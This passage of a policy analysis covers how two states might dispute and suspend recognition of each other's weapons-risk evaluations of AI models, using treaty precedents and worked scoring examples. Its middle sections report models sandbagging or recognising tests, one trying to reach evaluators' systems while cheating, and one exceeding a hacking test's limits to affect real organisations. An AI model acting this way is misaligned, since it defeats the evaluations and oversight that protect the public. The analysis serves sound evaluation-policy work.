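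These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the weekly harm were 1,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and a rumour would justify a restriction. By the same reasoning, a state could ban every model it had not tested itself, and recognition would lose its purpose. An agreement should therefore require some minimum evidence however high the stakes, such as one documented test in which an identified version exceeded the agreed threshold.

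A permanent ban needs stronger evidence than a temporary restriction because State B can soon learn more. The longer duration does not by itself raise the threshold. Over 100 weeks, a ban causes a loss of 100 units and a dangerous model left on sale causes a loss of 2,000, so the threshold is still 5%. At *p* = 30%, the expected loss over 100 weeks is 600 units if Model M stays on sale and 100 if State B bans it for the whole period. If State B instead restricts it for four weeks, runs a conclusive test, and continues the ban only if the test confirms the danger, the loss is 4 units if the finding was wrong and 100 if it was right, or about 33 on average. This average is lower than the loss from an immediate permanent ban because State B can lift the restriction after four weeks if the finding was wrong.

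These harms may also change with time. After some months, customers will have rebuilt their products around another model and State A may have retaliated, so a week's restriction might do 5 units of harm. Better defences might also have cut the weekly harm from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted to 10 units. The threshold would then be 50%, and a result that justified the first month's restriction might no longer be enough.

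### Whether a low bar invites protectionism

A government with a domestic AI industry could abuse a 5% threshold. Suppose each week's restriction of Model M brings State B's own developers 0.8 units of extra business. If State B counts that gain and ignores State A's losses, its net loss appears to be only 0.2 units, and it will restrict the model at a 1% chance of danger. The rule is neutral between the two states only if State B also counts foreign developers' losses.

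Protectionist motives are hard to prove afterwards. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the European ban on hormone-treated beef did not rest on a proper risk assessment, but it rejected the claim that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. State A could therefore show that the evidence for a restriction was inadequate and still fail to prove protectionism.

Raising the threshold to 50% would force State B to leave Model M on sale at a 30% chance of danger, at an average net loss of 5 units a week. It would be better to keep the threshold low and limit what a dishonest government can gain. The agreement could make every emergency restriction lapse after 30 days unless State B produces new evidence, such as a second team's result. An unfounded restriction would then cause a loss of about 4 units before it ended.

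State B should also have to run the same test on comparable models from its own developers. If a domestic model scored 60 and stayed on sale without restriction, State A would have good evidence of discrimination. Any second emergency restriction on the same version should require a joint test by both states' laboratories, because State B could otherwise let one restriction lapse and impose another the next day.

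## Finding out why the first assessment missed it

Now that Model M is restricted, State A and State B can find out why one laboratory scored it at 31 and the other at 62. State B's next step depends on the reason. A better laboratory is needed if State A's laboratory made a mistake it would repeat, and a better rule on updates is needed if the developer changed the model after certification. No existing agreement prescribes such an inquiry, so the procedure described here is inferred from ordinary experimental design and from what evaluators have published about their own tests.

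### Four explanations

State A's laboratory may have tested the model badly. It may have made a mistake, such as choosing a setting that cut answers short, or it may have followed its protocol correctly but still drawn out less of the model's ability than other laboratories could have at the time.

Elicitation may also have improved since certification. In nine months evaluators find better prompts, give models better tools and learn how much extra computation helps, so the laboratory's findings can be out of date even if its work was good at the time.

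Since the first assessment, the developer may have trained the model further, rewritten its standing instructions, or added tools such as web search or code execution. The safeguards may have weakened because the developer relaxed a filter or users found a way around it. A third party may have altered the model, for example by downloading published weights and training them further.

Finally, the model may have performed below its ability when State A tested it. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model does it strategically.

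The explanations can overlap. A search tool is part of the model if ordinary users get it with the product, and part of the elicitation if only the evaluators attached it. Further training is a change to the model when a third party does it, but elicitation when a laboratory does it to see what a third party could achieve. The two states should agree on these boundaries before they run any tests, because afterwards each will be tempted to move points into whichever category suits it.

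### Running both methods on both versions

To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model, the laboratories can run State A's original method and State B's newer one on both the certified version and the current version. They need to keep the tasks, the marking and the safeguard settings the same throughout. Suppose they get these scores:

| | Certified version | Current version |
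|---|---|---|
| State A's original method | 31 | 38 |
| State B's newer method | 55 | 62 |

State B's method produces scores 24 points higher than State A's on both the certified and current versions of the model. The current version scores 7 points higher than the certified one under either method. Better elicitation therefore accounts for 24 of the 31 points between the two original scores, and changes to the model account for the other 7.

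Even if the developer had not changed Model M after certification, State B's method would have scored it at 55, above the threshold of 50. State B shouldn't rely too heavily on this score, because with only 100 tasks the interval runs from about 45 to 65.

The 7-point difference could also be luck. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the laboratories can compare them task by task. If the current version solves seven tasks that the certified version fails, and the certified version solves none that the current version fails, luck alone would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If the current version gains 15 tasks and loses eight, luck would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

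If the 7-point change is real, the laboratories can find its cause by changing one component at a time. For example, if removing a search tool that the developer added in the fifth month lowers the score from 62 to 56, the tool explains most of the change. To test for a weakened filter, the laboratories need separate runs with the safeguards on, because the filter can't affect scores obtained with the safeguards off.

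Neither state has to share its elicitation methods, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns could be sensitive. If both laboratories have access to both versions, each can run its own method and exchange only the scores and a sample of the answers.

In this comparison, a mistake in State A's protocol would look the same as better elicitation, because it would lower the scores of both versions. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight sets of cybersecurity questions on ten models and found 15 recurring faults of this kind. One set cut off models' output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which reasons before it answers, reached a line break while still reasoning, so the marker received blanks. Correcting this and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.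 A second team that reran the faulty protocol would have got the same invalid score.

The line-break fault affected only one of the ten models, but several other faults distorted scores as badly. A prompt-formatting fault affected four models and typically left them about 81 points behind comparable models. The choice of program for extracting answers from a model's text affected eight models, but the median effect was only 1.3 points. State A and State B should therefore read a sample of the original answers before they attribute 24 points to progress in elicitation, since blank answers would be easy to spot.

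### What a good laboratory could have found at the time

The laboratories need a fifth run to find out how many of the 24 points State A could have obtained when it certified the model. This run should test the certified version with the best methods available on the date of certification. If it scores 47, for example, methods that already existed would have added 16 points to State A's result, and later methods added the other 8.

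State B can argue that a laboratory that missed 16 points tested poorly. State A can answer that 47 is still below 50, so a better laboratory would have issued the same finding. The fifth run can't settle this, because its interval is about 37 to 57. Good testing would have stopped the certification if the true figure is 55, but not if it is 40. The test would need more than 1,000 tasks, over ten times as many as the two states agreed on, for an interval around 47 to exclude 50.

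The score of 47 also depends on which methods count as available. If one developer privately knew a better technique that would raise the score to 52, it would be unreasonable to expect State A's laboratory to have used it. A fair list would contain only techniques that were documented before the certification and that a government laboratory could have afforded. Hindsight could still distort the choice, since investigators now know which techniques work on Model M. A third laboratory that has not seen State B's results could instead choose the methods and tune them on other tasks. Whoever decides the dispute would have to judge whether a shortfall counts as fault when it might not have changed the outcome.

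State A's logs may contain more direct evidence, namely whether the score was still rising when the test ended. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, measure this with a simple formula:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in computation, and they treat anything below 1 as a sign that the score has nearly levelled off. Suppose Model M had solved 28 tasks by the time it had used half its budget and 31 by the end. Then g is 3/0.301, or about 10. State A's laboratory would have stopped the test while the score was still climbing, and a careful laboratory would have reported that. A value near zero would help State A's case, although a score can also level off because the method allows too few attempts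 or a tool keeps timing out.

### When model and method interact

The division into 24 and 7 was easy because State B's newer method added the same number of points to both versions. If the certified version had instead scored 40 with the newer method, and the other three scores had stayed the same, the newer method would have added 9 points to the certified version and 24 to the current one. The changes to the model would have added 7 points under the old method and 22 under the newer one.

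There is then no single correct way to divide the 31 points. If an investigator improves the method first and then updates the model, elicitation accounts for 9 points and the model for 22. In the reverse order, elicitation accounts for 24 and the model for 7. Averaging the two orders gives 16.5 for elicitation and 14.5 for the model, but that is only a convention. It is more informative to report that elicitation alone adds 9 points, the update alone adds 7, and the two together add a further 15 because some of the newer techniques help only the updated model.

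State B cannot fairly say that State A's finding about the certified version was wrong. Even with methods from nine months later, that version scores 40, and its interval ends just below 50. Model M exceeded the threshold because the developer updated it and evaluators learned to make better use of the updated model, so the gap in the agreement was that it did not require retesting after an update.

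Some interaction is likely in practice. McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with a fixed budget can understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models keep gaining from extra computation after older ones stop. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, the two oldest of six models levelled off early, while the later ones generally continued to improve. Comparing results on the current version alone would therefore tend to exaggerate how much State A missed on the older one.

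### How much better elicitation has added in published tests

McFadyen and colleagues have made the most systematic measurement of what extra computation adds. In their main experiment, they gave six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, five tests in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five separate attempts at every task with feedback on whether its submissions were correct, and five without it. The budgets went up to 30 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

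Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on the mathematics problems by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Both gains varied greatly between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. On the medical test and one of the programming tests, the extra budget added 0.3 points. The 71 hacking puzzles in the institute's separate data may be closer to a weapons-risk test, and all ten models that attempted them were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

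Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its scores on all five tests in the main experiment, by 6.4 to 17.3 points. Some of this gain would not help an attacker, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and an attacker has no answer key to pick out the right one. When they counted only the first or last submission from the models that got no feedback, the scores fell on most tests. State B should check whether its own score of 62 depends on a similar rule.

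The effect of a larger budget also varies with the task in other studies. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), researchers improved a hacking agent's performance by more than 40% with less than $36 of computation. But in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which used a different set of hacking tasks, one model's success rate barely changed when evaluators doubled its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. State B can't assume that a small budget explains State A's low score until it has tested the certified version with the larger budget.

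Further training can make a much larger difference, mostly when a model has been refusing to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss further before release, to estimate what a skilled attacker with a large computing budget could get from it. The released model scored about zero on one set of biological-risk questions because it refused them all, but after further training it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The gains in biology came mainly from ending the refusals and using a web browser.

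The same approach did little for hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, and the improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. OpenAI's other techniques for hacking added at most four points each. On long exercises that simulate a network attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The gpt-oss results date from August 2025, and newer models are far better at hacking, so these results are better evidence of what causes a gain than of how large it would be now.

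By these measurements, 24 points would be a large gain from computation alone, but several techniques together could plausibly produce it. If State A tested with the safeguards on and State B with them off, refusals could account for most of the difference. The laboratories should check for this first, because they only have to count the refusals in State A's logs.

### How a certified model changes

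Two different models can carry the same name. McFadyen and colleagues report that Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute two successive versions of a model called Mythos Preview, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A finding about "Mythos Preview" would have been ambiguous even within one laboratory. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and caution that their figures are not exactly comparable with those OpenAI published for the released model. If State A certified a version that the developer then kept changing for another month, the certified version may never have been on sale.

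Safeguards also change from one version to the next. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations. They could still bypass every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. An equally large weakening of safeguards would undo a finding that depended on them, even if the model had gained no new capabilities.

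Alterations by third parties are hard to classify when the developer has published the weights. Anyone with the skill and money can train the model further, and people had already released versions of many open models with the refusals removed before OpenAI published gpt-oss. The certifying laboratory can foresee this, so it should test what further training would achieve. If State A didn't test this, the alteration is a change to the model and also reveals a gap in the original assessment. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an outsider can usually add tools and instructions but can't change the weights, and the developer should have a record of anything it allowed.

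### Models that suspect a test

The possibility that Model M underperformed on purpose is the hardest to check. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the AI Security Institute's work, reports that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted, but that at the end of 2025 the institute had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

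Since then, models have become much more likely to notice a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the results accompanying UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

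A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may do its best even if it does. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models hide their abilities. Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that awareness of a test could mask dangerous capabilities, but most measurements so far cover how models behave rather than what they can do.

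Anthropic's own audits have the same limitation. For Mythos 5.2, its reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

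*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how to measure the effect. The researcher gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task on which they tended to cheat, then repeated it with one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the slightly older Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days, its author calls it very tentative, and it concerns honesty rather than ability. But it suggests that a minor update can change how a model responds to a test, so a method that worked on the certified version may not work on the current one.

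State A and State B could adapt this design. They would give the certified version its 100 tasks twice, once telling it that it was being tested and once disguising the tasks as ordinary work. If it scored 31 when told and 45 when not, awareness of the test would probably explain the difference. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that awareness had no effect, because the model might have recognised the test both times. If State B's method happened to look less like a test, sandbagging would look like better elicitation in the four-way comparison, so some of the 24 points could be due to sandbagging.

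Another check is to train the model a little on harmless tasks. A model that is hiding an ability should recover it sooner than a model that has to learn it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports encouraging results, but on only ten models, and cautions that some of the models built to hide an ability may be easier to expose than one that does so for its own reasons. Some newer test models resist training, and a low score may also mean that the ability is gone, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. So if training recovered nothing, that would not clear Model M.

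The two states may disagree about why the first assessment missed the problem, even with good evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking test at the AI Security Institute and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43, with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards disabled. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated copies of the original test at the institute to find the causes, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The institute and Anthropic published their findings on the same day but, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater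 awareness of being tested. Two governments with a trade relationship at stake should expect at least as much difficulty agreeing.

### Records that must exist beforehand

The most important record is an archived copy of the certified weights, with a hash, or digital fingerprint, that proves nobody has altered it. Suppose the developer has deleted the weights. The laboratories still have State A's original score of 31, and they can still test the current version with both methods and get 38 and 62. But no analysis of the current version can show how the certified version would have scored with the newer method. A score of 55 would mean that State A's finding was probably wrong, while a score of 40 would mean that it was probably right. The fifth run is also impossible without the certified weights.

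The archive should hold the standing instructions, the software that ran the model and any tools it used, as well as the weights. Some tools can't be archived. A web search, for example, may return different pages nine months later, so the log should include what each tool returned on the day.

The agreement needs to guarantee access to the old version of the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that by late September 2026 Anthropic had reportedly declined twice within a month to submit a new model to the AI Security Institute. A developer may be even less willing to reopen an old version for an inquiry that could shut it out of a market. The developer could keep a sealed copy of the weights, give both states its hash, and accept a duty to run it for either laboratory on request. Governments would then not need to hold the weights themselves,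 which would create another target for thieves.

Test logs should contain every prompt, every raw answer and its mark, and the settings that affected them. Berriche and colleagues list nine such settings, including the limit on answer length, the signals that end an answer, the scoring rule and the treatment of invalid answers. With the raw answers, State B can re-mark the first test under a different rule and measure the effect of the marking alone. If the logs lack those answers, it has to generate new ones, and a change in the score could come from either the marking or the answers.

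Logs also protect State A, because a model can seem to have an ability it lacks. The AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. If similar cheating had succeeded on some of State B's tasks, the score of 62 would be too high, and State A could find out only by reading the transcripts.

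The laboratory should also record its elicitation budget: the computation and attempts per task, the staff time spent on prompts and tools, and any further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a score without these details describes only one test configuration. The laboratory should then explain why it thought this effort was sufficient. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires elicitation to match the resources of the people who might plausibly misuse the model. The assessors approved of the principle but wanted to know what resources the developer had in mind. State A's laboratory should give a figure, so that both states know whether it was testing for misuse by a student with a laptop or by a group with a million dollars.

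A log from a test with a large token budget is also more useful later than one from a test with a small budget. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), comparisons between budgets are most credible when researchers take one completed run and calculate what it would have achieved with less. They can't use the same method to calculate results for a larger budget. If State A had allowed 10 million tokens per task, both states could now read off the score at 1 million. If it allowed only 1 million, the laboratories have to run the archived version again to find out what the model would do with 10 million.

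Finally, the laboratory has to record which safeguards were on, which version of each filter it used, and which tasks the model refused. Without that record, nobody can tell how many of Model M's 69 failures were refusals. If the model refused 30 tasks and attempted but failed the other 39, its score of 31 would reflect the filter almost as much as the model's ability, and a weakened filter could explain much of the later rise. If State A also deleted its logs, the only way to find out is to test the archived version with its original filters, which the developer may have replaced months ago.

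The recognition agreement should require all these records on the day of certification, before anyone knows whether they will help or hurt. State A and the developer should keep them as long as anyone uses the certified version or a later version that relies on the same finding.

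## Suspending recognition: what to suspend, and how fast

State B's emergency restriction keeps Model M from users but leaves State A's finding in force. If the restriction has to lapse after 30 days, the finding would then oblige State B to readmit the model. To prevent this, State B can suspend recognition, which means temporarily refusing some or all of State A's findings. It can also seek withdrawal, which removes a laboratory or certificate from the recognised list. Treaties on medicines, aircraft and other products set out procedures for such steps. Nobody has applied them to a weapons-risk finding, so how they would apply to Model M is an inference.

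### Choosing the scope

The narrowest option is to suspend one finding, so that State B stops relying on State A's conclusion about Model M but still accepts everything else. The European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), which rewrote one annex of its 1998 agreement with the United States, contains a rule of this kind for inspections of medicine factories. The annex is a close parallel because it covers the work of government inspectors rather than private laboratories. Accepting a report under the annex means only relying on the facts the inspectors found. Either side may refuse a single report if, for example, the report contains serious inconsistencies or later monitoring finds defects in the product. It must give its reasons and may ask the inspectors for clarification.

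State B could instead suspend one type of finding, such as every biological finding that rests on the same protocol, and keep accepting State A's cyber findings. This works only if the agreement lists separately each type of finding a laboratory may certify. National measurement institutes, which recognise one another's calibrations, keep such a list. BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024), a guide from the international bureau of weights and measures, requires regional organisations to track whether each published capability is still valid. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act uses codes for the types of AI system a laboratory may assess. A weapons-risk agreement could have separate entries for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber findings, and for each test method.

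A broader suspension would cover everything from one laboratory, and an even broader one would cover every weapons-risk finding from State A. Ending the whole agreement would also stop recognition in any other field it covers, such as medical devices.

Widening the suspension quickly adds to the retesting State B has to do. Suppose the laboratory that issued the finding on Model M has 40 findings in force, 12 of which used the same biological protocol, and State A's three laboratories have 90 between them. If State B can retest two models a month, it needs six months to replace the 12 findings, 20 months to replace the laboratory's 40, and almost four years to replace all 90.

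When laboratories drop out faster than others can take over their work, certificates can go unmonitored. This happened in Europe after a scandal over faulty breast implants, when regulators tightened their checks on the laboratories that certify medical devices. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, reported that 55 joint inspections had reduced the number of European and Swiss laboratories from about 80 to fewer than 60. About 3,000 certificates then had no laboratory monitoring them, and many manufacturers had trouble finding a new laboratory at short notice.

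The right scope also depends on why the first assessment missed the problem. If the developer's update introduced the problem, State B has nothing to suspend, because State A's finding is still correct for the certified version. State B should treat the updated version as uncertified and ask for a new test.

If evaluators have learned to elicit more from models since State A's test, the certified version may now score 55 even though the laboratory did good work at the time. State B should suspend the finding on Model M and check other findings of the same age, because the newer techniques may put other models' scores above 50 too. Suspending the laboratory would achieve little, since it can adopt the techniques for its next test. State B's own findings from that period are just as out of date, so it would look biased if it reopened only State A's.

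If the laboratory made a mistake, the suspension should cover only the findings that the mistake could have affected. A setting that cut answers short in the biological test puts all 12 biological findings in doubt but gives no reason to distrust the cyber ones. Suspending the whole laboratory would be reasonable if the mistake revealed a general weakness. For example, if nobody there ever read the raw answers, blank answers could have gone unnoticed in any of its tests.

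If Model M hid its abilities, another laboratory using a similar test would probably have got a low score as well. State B should then suspend recognition of findings on closely related models that could have recognised the test. The laboratory that tested Model M could go on certifying other models.

None of these explanations alone justifies suspending every finding from State A or ending the agreement. Steps that broad make sense if State A's oversight has failed, for instance because its regulator knew about the faulty setting and did not disclose it, or because its laboratories have lost the legal power to examine models.

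On the first day, State B will not know which explanation is right. It should suspend the one finding and widen the suspension as evidence arrives, even though the 11 other models tested with the same protocol will stay on sale. It can limit that risk by asking at once for the logs of those 11 tests. Checking the logs for a shared faulty setting should take days, while retesting the models would take months.

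### The 1998 agreement

Article 8 of the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* sets out how to suspend a laboratory. State B would write to State A that it intends to suspend the laboratory, giving objective reasons for doubting its competence or compliance. State A would have to tell the laboratory promptly, so that it could refute the criticism or correct the fault. A committee of regulators for that field would have 10 days from the notice to settle the matter. If it failed, the agreement's joint committee would have another 10 days. If neither committee reached a decision, the suspension would take effect at State B's request.

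State A could therefore delay the suspension for about 20 days, or about 10 if the field has no committee of its own, but not prevent it. The joint committee may order a check of the laboratory, which the laboratory's own government would normally carry out. State A might argue that ordering a check counts as a decision and so stops the suspension. But the committee acts only by unanimous consent, so State B could refuse to vote for a check unless the laboratory stayed suspended during it.

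Withdrawal under Article 9 is slower, and State A can block it. The laboratory has at least 30 days to respond, and State A has 60 days to confirm or oppose the proposal. If State A opposes it by defending the laboratory's competence, the laboratory stays on the list. The two sides may then verify the laboratory together, but the article sets no deadline for this. After the verification, State B can propose withdrawal again.

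A deadlock thus favours State B under Article 8 and State A under Article 9. The difference is reasonable if suspension is short and withdrawal is permanent. But an Article 8 suspension lasts until both sides agree on the laboratory's future, so State B could prolong it for years by withholding agreement. State A would then gain almost nothing from prevailing on withdrawal.

Article 16 allows a party to suspend its obligations for a whole field, but only on three grounds. Two concern a loss of market access, either because the other side has broken the agreement or because it has introduced new test requirements without recognising the laboratories designated to meet them. The third is that the other side no longer has authorities capable of carrying out the agreement. Neither a dangerous product nor a single bad test is a ground for suspension. State B could use the third ground if State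 A's law no longer let its laboratories examine models. Otherwise Article 16 is more useful to State A, which could argue that an unjustified refusal of its findings had deprived its developers of market access.

The European side used Article 16 in January 2003 to suspend the whole annex on electrical safety. In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the Council of the European Union accused the United States of failing to follow the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories, in particular on the US workplace safety agency's reliance on European governments' inspections of those laboratories. The suspension followed what the decision calls numerous consultations and took effect on publication, a week after adoption. The Council asked the European Commission for a progress report within three years but set no end date. In May 2023,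 the European industry association Orgalim (2023) was still calling for a transatlantic recognition agreement covering electrical equipment.

Article 21 lets either party terminate the agreement, or a single annex, on six months' written notice without proving a breach. Termination is far too slow to protect anyone from Model M, though a state might use it after concluding that the whole arrangement had failed.

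The medicines annex replaces Articles 8 and 9 with a faster procedure. Either side may suspend recognition of one of the other's inspection authorities by sending written, objective reasons, with no waiting period. If the other side or the authority asks, the two sides must promptly discuss the suspension and what would end it. As an exception to normal practice, each side may also inspect a factory in the other's territory if it gives written notice and lets the local authority join. The AI equivalent would be State B testing the certified version itself while State A's evaluators watched.

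### Aircraft, IT security and the Swiss agreement

The FAA's aviation agreement with the European Community requires consultations before either side can suspend anything. When one side requests them, the other must reply promptly and begin consultations within 45 days. If they fail to settle a disagreement about findings, either side may give written notice, with reasons, that it will stop accepting the disputed kind of finding 30 days later. Either side may also terminate the agreement on 60 days' notice without consultations, so if the other side were slow to consult, a party could end the whole agreement sooner than it could suspend one set of findings.

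These long periods suit aviation better than AI. A design approval may cover hundreds of aircraft already in service, and either side can use its separate power to take immediate safety measures against a particular defect. An abrupt halt to new approvals would mostly disrupt manufacturers. New AI models come out every few months, so a 75-day delay could oblige State B to accept several more findings from a laboratory it distrusts.

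The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers security certificates for IT products and is not legally binding. Its members are expected to settle disagreements by discussion, and if the talks fail, each may refuse the disputed certificates. The arrangement sets no deadline for the talks. Under such a rule, State B could refuse Model M's certificate without criticizing State A's laboratory, but State A could delay the refusal by prolonging the talks.

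The European Union's *Agreement between the European Community and the Swiss Confederation on mutual recognition* (2002) requires a laboratory's own government to suspend it. A party may contest a laboratory's competence only in exceptional circumstances, by sending a reasoned argument to the other party and the chair of the joint committee. Once the committee confirms that the parties disagree, both must check the laboratory together, and its home authority must suspend it until the committee reaches agreement, unless the committee decides otherwise. Because the committee acts by mutual agreement, the home government cannot use its vote to keep the laboratory operating.

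This spares State A the embarrassment of having a foreign government suspend its laboratory, but it depends on State A's cooperation. In the European Union, the Commission can suspend an unqualified laboratory if the member state fails to take corrective measures, according to the text of Article 37 of the AI Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Two sovereign states have no such authority above them, so State B would also need the right to stop accepting the laboratory's findings on its own.

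The Swiss agreement also shows the danger of tying recognition to other matters. If either side terminates it, six other agreements end with it after six months, including those on air transport and the free movement of persons. A government would be unlikely to terminate it over a dispute about laboratory tests.

| Agreement | Can the other side prevent suspension? | Who can cancel recognition of earlier findings? | Notice needed to leave |
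|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 agreement | No, but it can delay it for about 20 days | The recognising side's regulator | Six months |
| Medicines annex | No | The recognising side | Six months |
| Aviation agreement | No, but it can delay it for 75 days or more | Nobody, under the suspension article | 60 days |
| Swiss agreement | No, once the committee has confirmed the disagreement | The certifying side's authority | Six months, and six other agreements end too |
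| Common Criteria | No, but it can prolong the talks | Each member, for disputed certificates | Members can leave individually |

The timeline below assumes that State B sends its first notice on day 0, that State A resists for as long as the rules allow, and that talks with no fixed deadline last 30 days. It also assumes that the aviation-style consultations fail on the day they begin.

| Day | 1998 agreement | Medicines annex | Aviation agreement | Swiss agreement | Common Criteria |
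|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | State B contests the laboratory | State B refuses the finding on Model M and suspends the laboratory | State B asks for consultations | State B contests the laboratory | State B asks for talks |
| 10 | The dispute goes to the joint committee | | | | |
| 20 | The laboratory's suspension begins | | | | |
| 30 | | | | State A must suspend its laboratory | State B declines Model M's certificate |
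| 45 | | | Consultations fail and State B gives notice | | |
| 75 | | | State B stops accepting new findings | | |

If State B restricted Model M on day 0 and the restriction lapsed on day 30, the 1998 procedure would finish before the restriction lapsed, and the aviation procedure would finish 45 days after. Under the aviation and Swiss procedures, State B would still be bound by the finding on Model M, because State A issued that finding before the suspension.

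### Findings issued before the suspension

Halting future findings does not affect models already on sale, including Model M. Under the aviation agreement, all earlier findings remain valid after a suspension or a termination. State B could use its power to take immediate safety measures to keep Model M off the market, but it would be restricting a model that it still officially recognised as posing no serious risk.

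Under the 1998 agreement, earlier results count as valid unless a regulator on the recognising side decides otherwise on grounds such as health, safety or the environment. The same exception applies to suspension, withdrawal and termination, and the medicines annex has a similar one for health and safety. State B's regulator could therefore reject the finding on Model M without State A's consent. It could do so on day 0, because the exception does not stop it from using its separate power to act against an unsafe product.

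Other agreements leave the decision to someone else. Under one agreement, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, results from before a laboratory's withdrawal stay valid unless the joint committee decides otherwise by consensus, so State A could preserve Model M's certificate by voting no. Under the European Union's agreement with Switzerland, certificates from before a withdrawal stay valid unless the certifying side's own authority limits or cancels them, so State A would judge its own laboratory's work.

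The AI Act has the most detailed rules, in *Article 36* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They do not cover weapons-risk findings, but they could serve as a template. A laboratory that loses its designation, even temporarily, has 10 days to tell the companies concerned. The national authority must assess the effect on existing certificates, report within three months, and make the laboratory suspend or withdraw any that were "unduly issued".

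Under Article 36, the other certificates remain valid after a suspension only in one of two cases. In the first, the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets a timetable for fixing the laboratory's problems. In the second, the authority confirms that the laboratory will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension, and that the laboratory or a substitute can look after the existing ones. After a withdrawal, certificates remain valid for nine months, but only if the authority finds no risk and another laboratory takes immediate responsibility and completes its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The authority can extend the nine months by three months at a time, for up to 12 months in total.

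A substitute laboratory would help State B, which could let the 11 other models stay on sale while a third state's laboratory retested them. But "unduly issued" would be a poor test for Model M. State A's laboratory arguably issued the certificate unduly if it cut the model's answers short, but not if it used the best methods of the time and evaluators later found better ones. Users could get the same help with weapons in either case, so the decision to suspend recognition should depend on how dangerous the model is now.

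State B could use the original scores to decide which of the 11 other models to examine first. Its newer method added 24 points to Model M's score. If it added the same to the others, a model that scored 45 would reach 69, and one that scored 10 would reach 34. If a 5% chance of danger again justifies a restriction, State B would probably restrict the higher-scoring model but might leave the other on sale.

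A change in the law can also end recognition of earlier certificates. On 26 May 2021 new EU rules on medical devices replaced those covered by the EU's agreement with Switzerland, which the two sides had not updated. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) told companies that day that existing certificates from Swiss laboratories were no longer valid in the EU. The notice alleges no fault in the devices or the laboratories. In March the EU had offered to accept existing certificates until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree in time. Switzerland went on recognising existing EU certificates. Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik's *MRA & CH*, an account from the German medical-technology industry, describes the EU's step as abrupt and reports a legal opinion challenging it.

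The same could happen if State B lowered its own threshold for weapons uplift from 50 to 40. Every model that had scored between 40 and 49 would lose its market at once, even though State A's measurements were still accurate. State B should be free to lower the threshold, but unless it has evidence of immediate danger, the agreement should give developers time to improve their safeguards or withdraw their models in an orderly way.

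### A clause for weapons-risk findings

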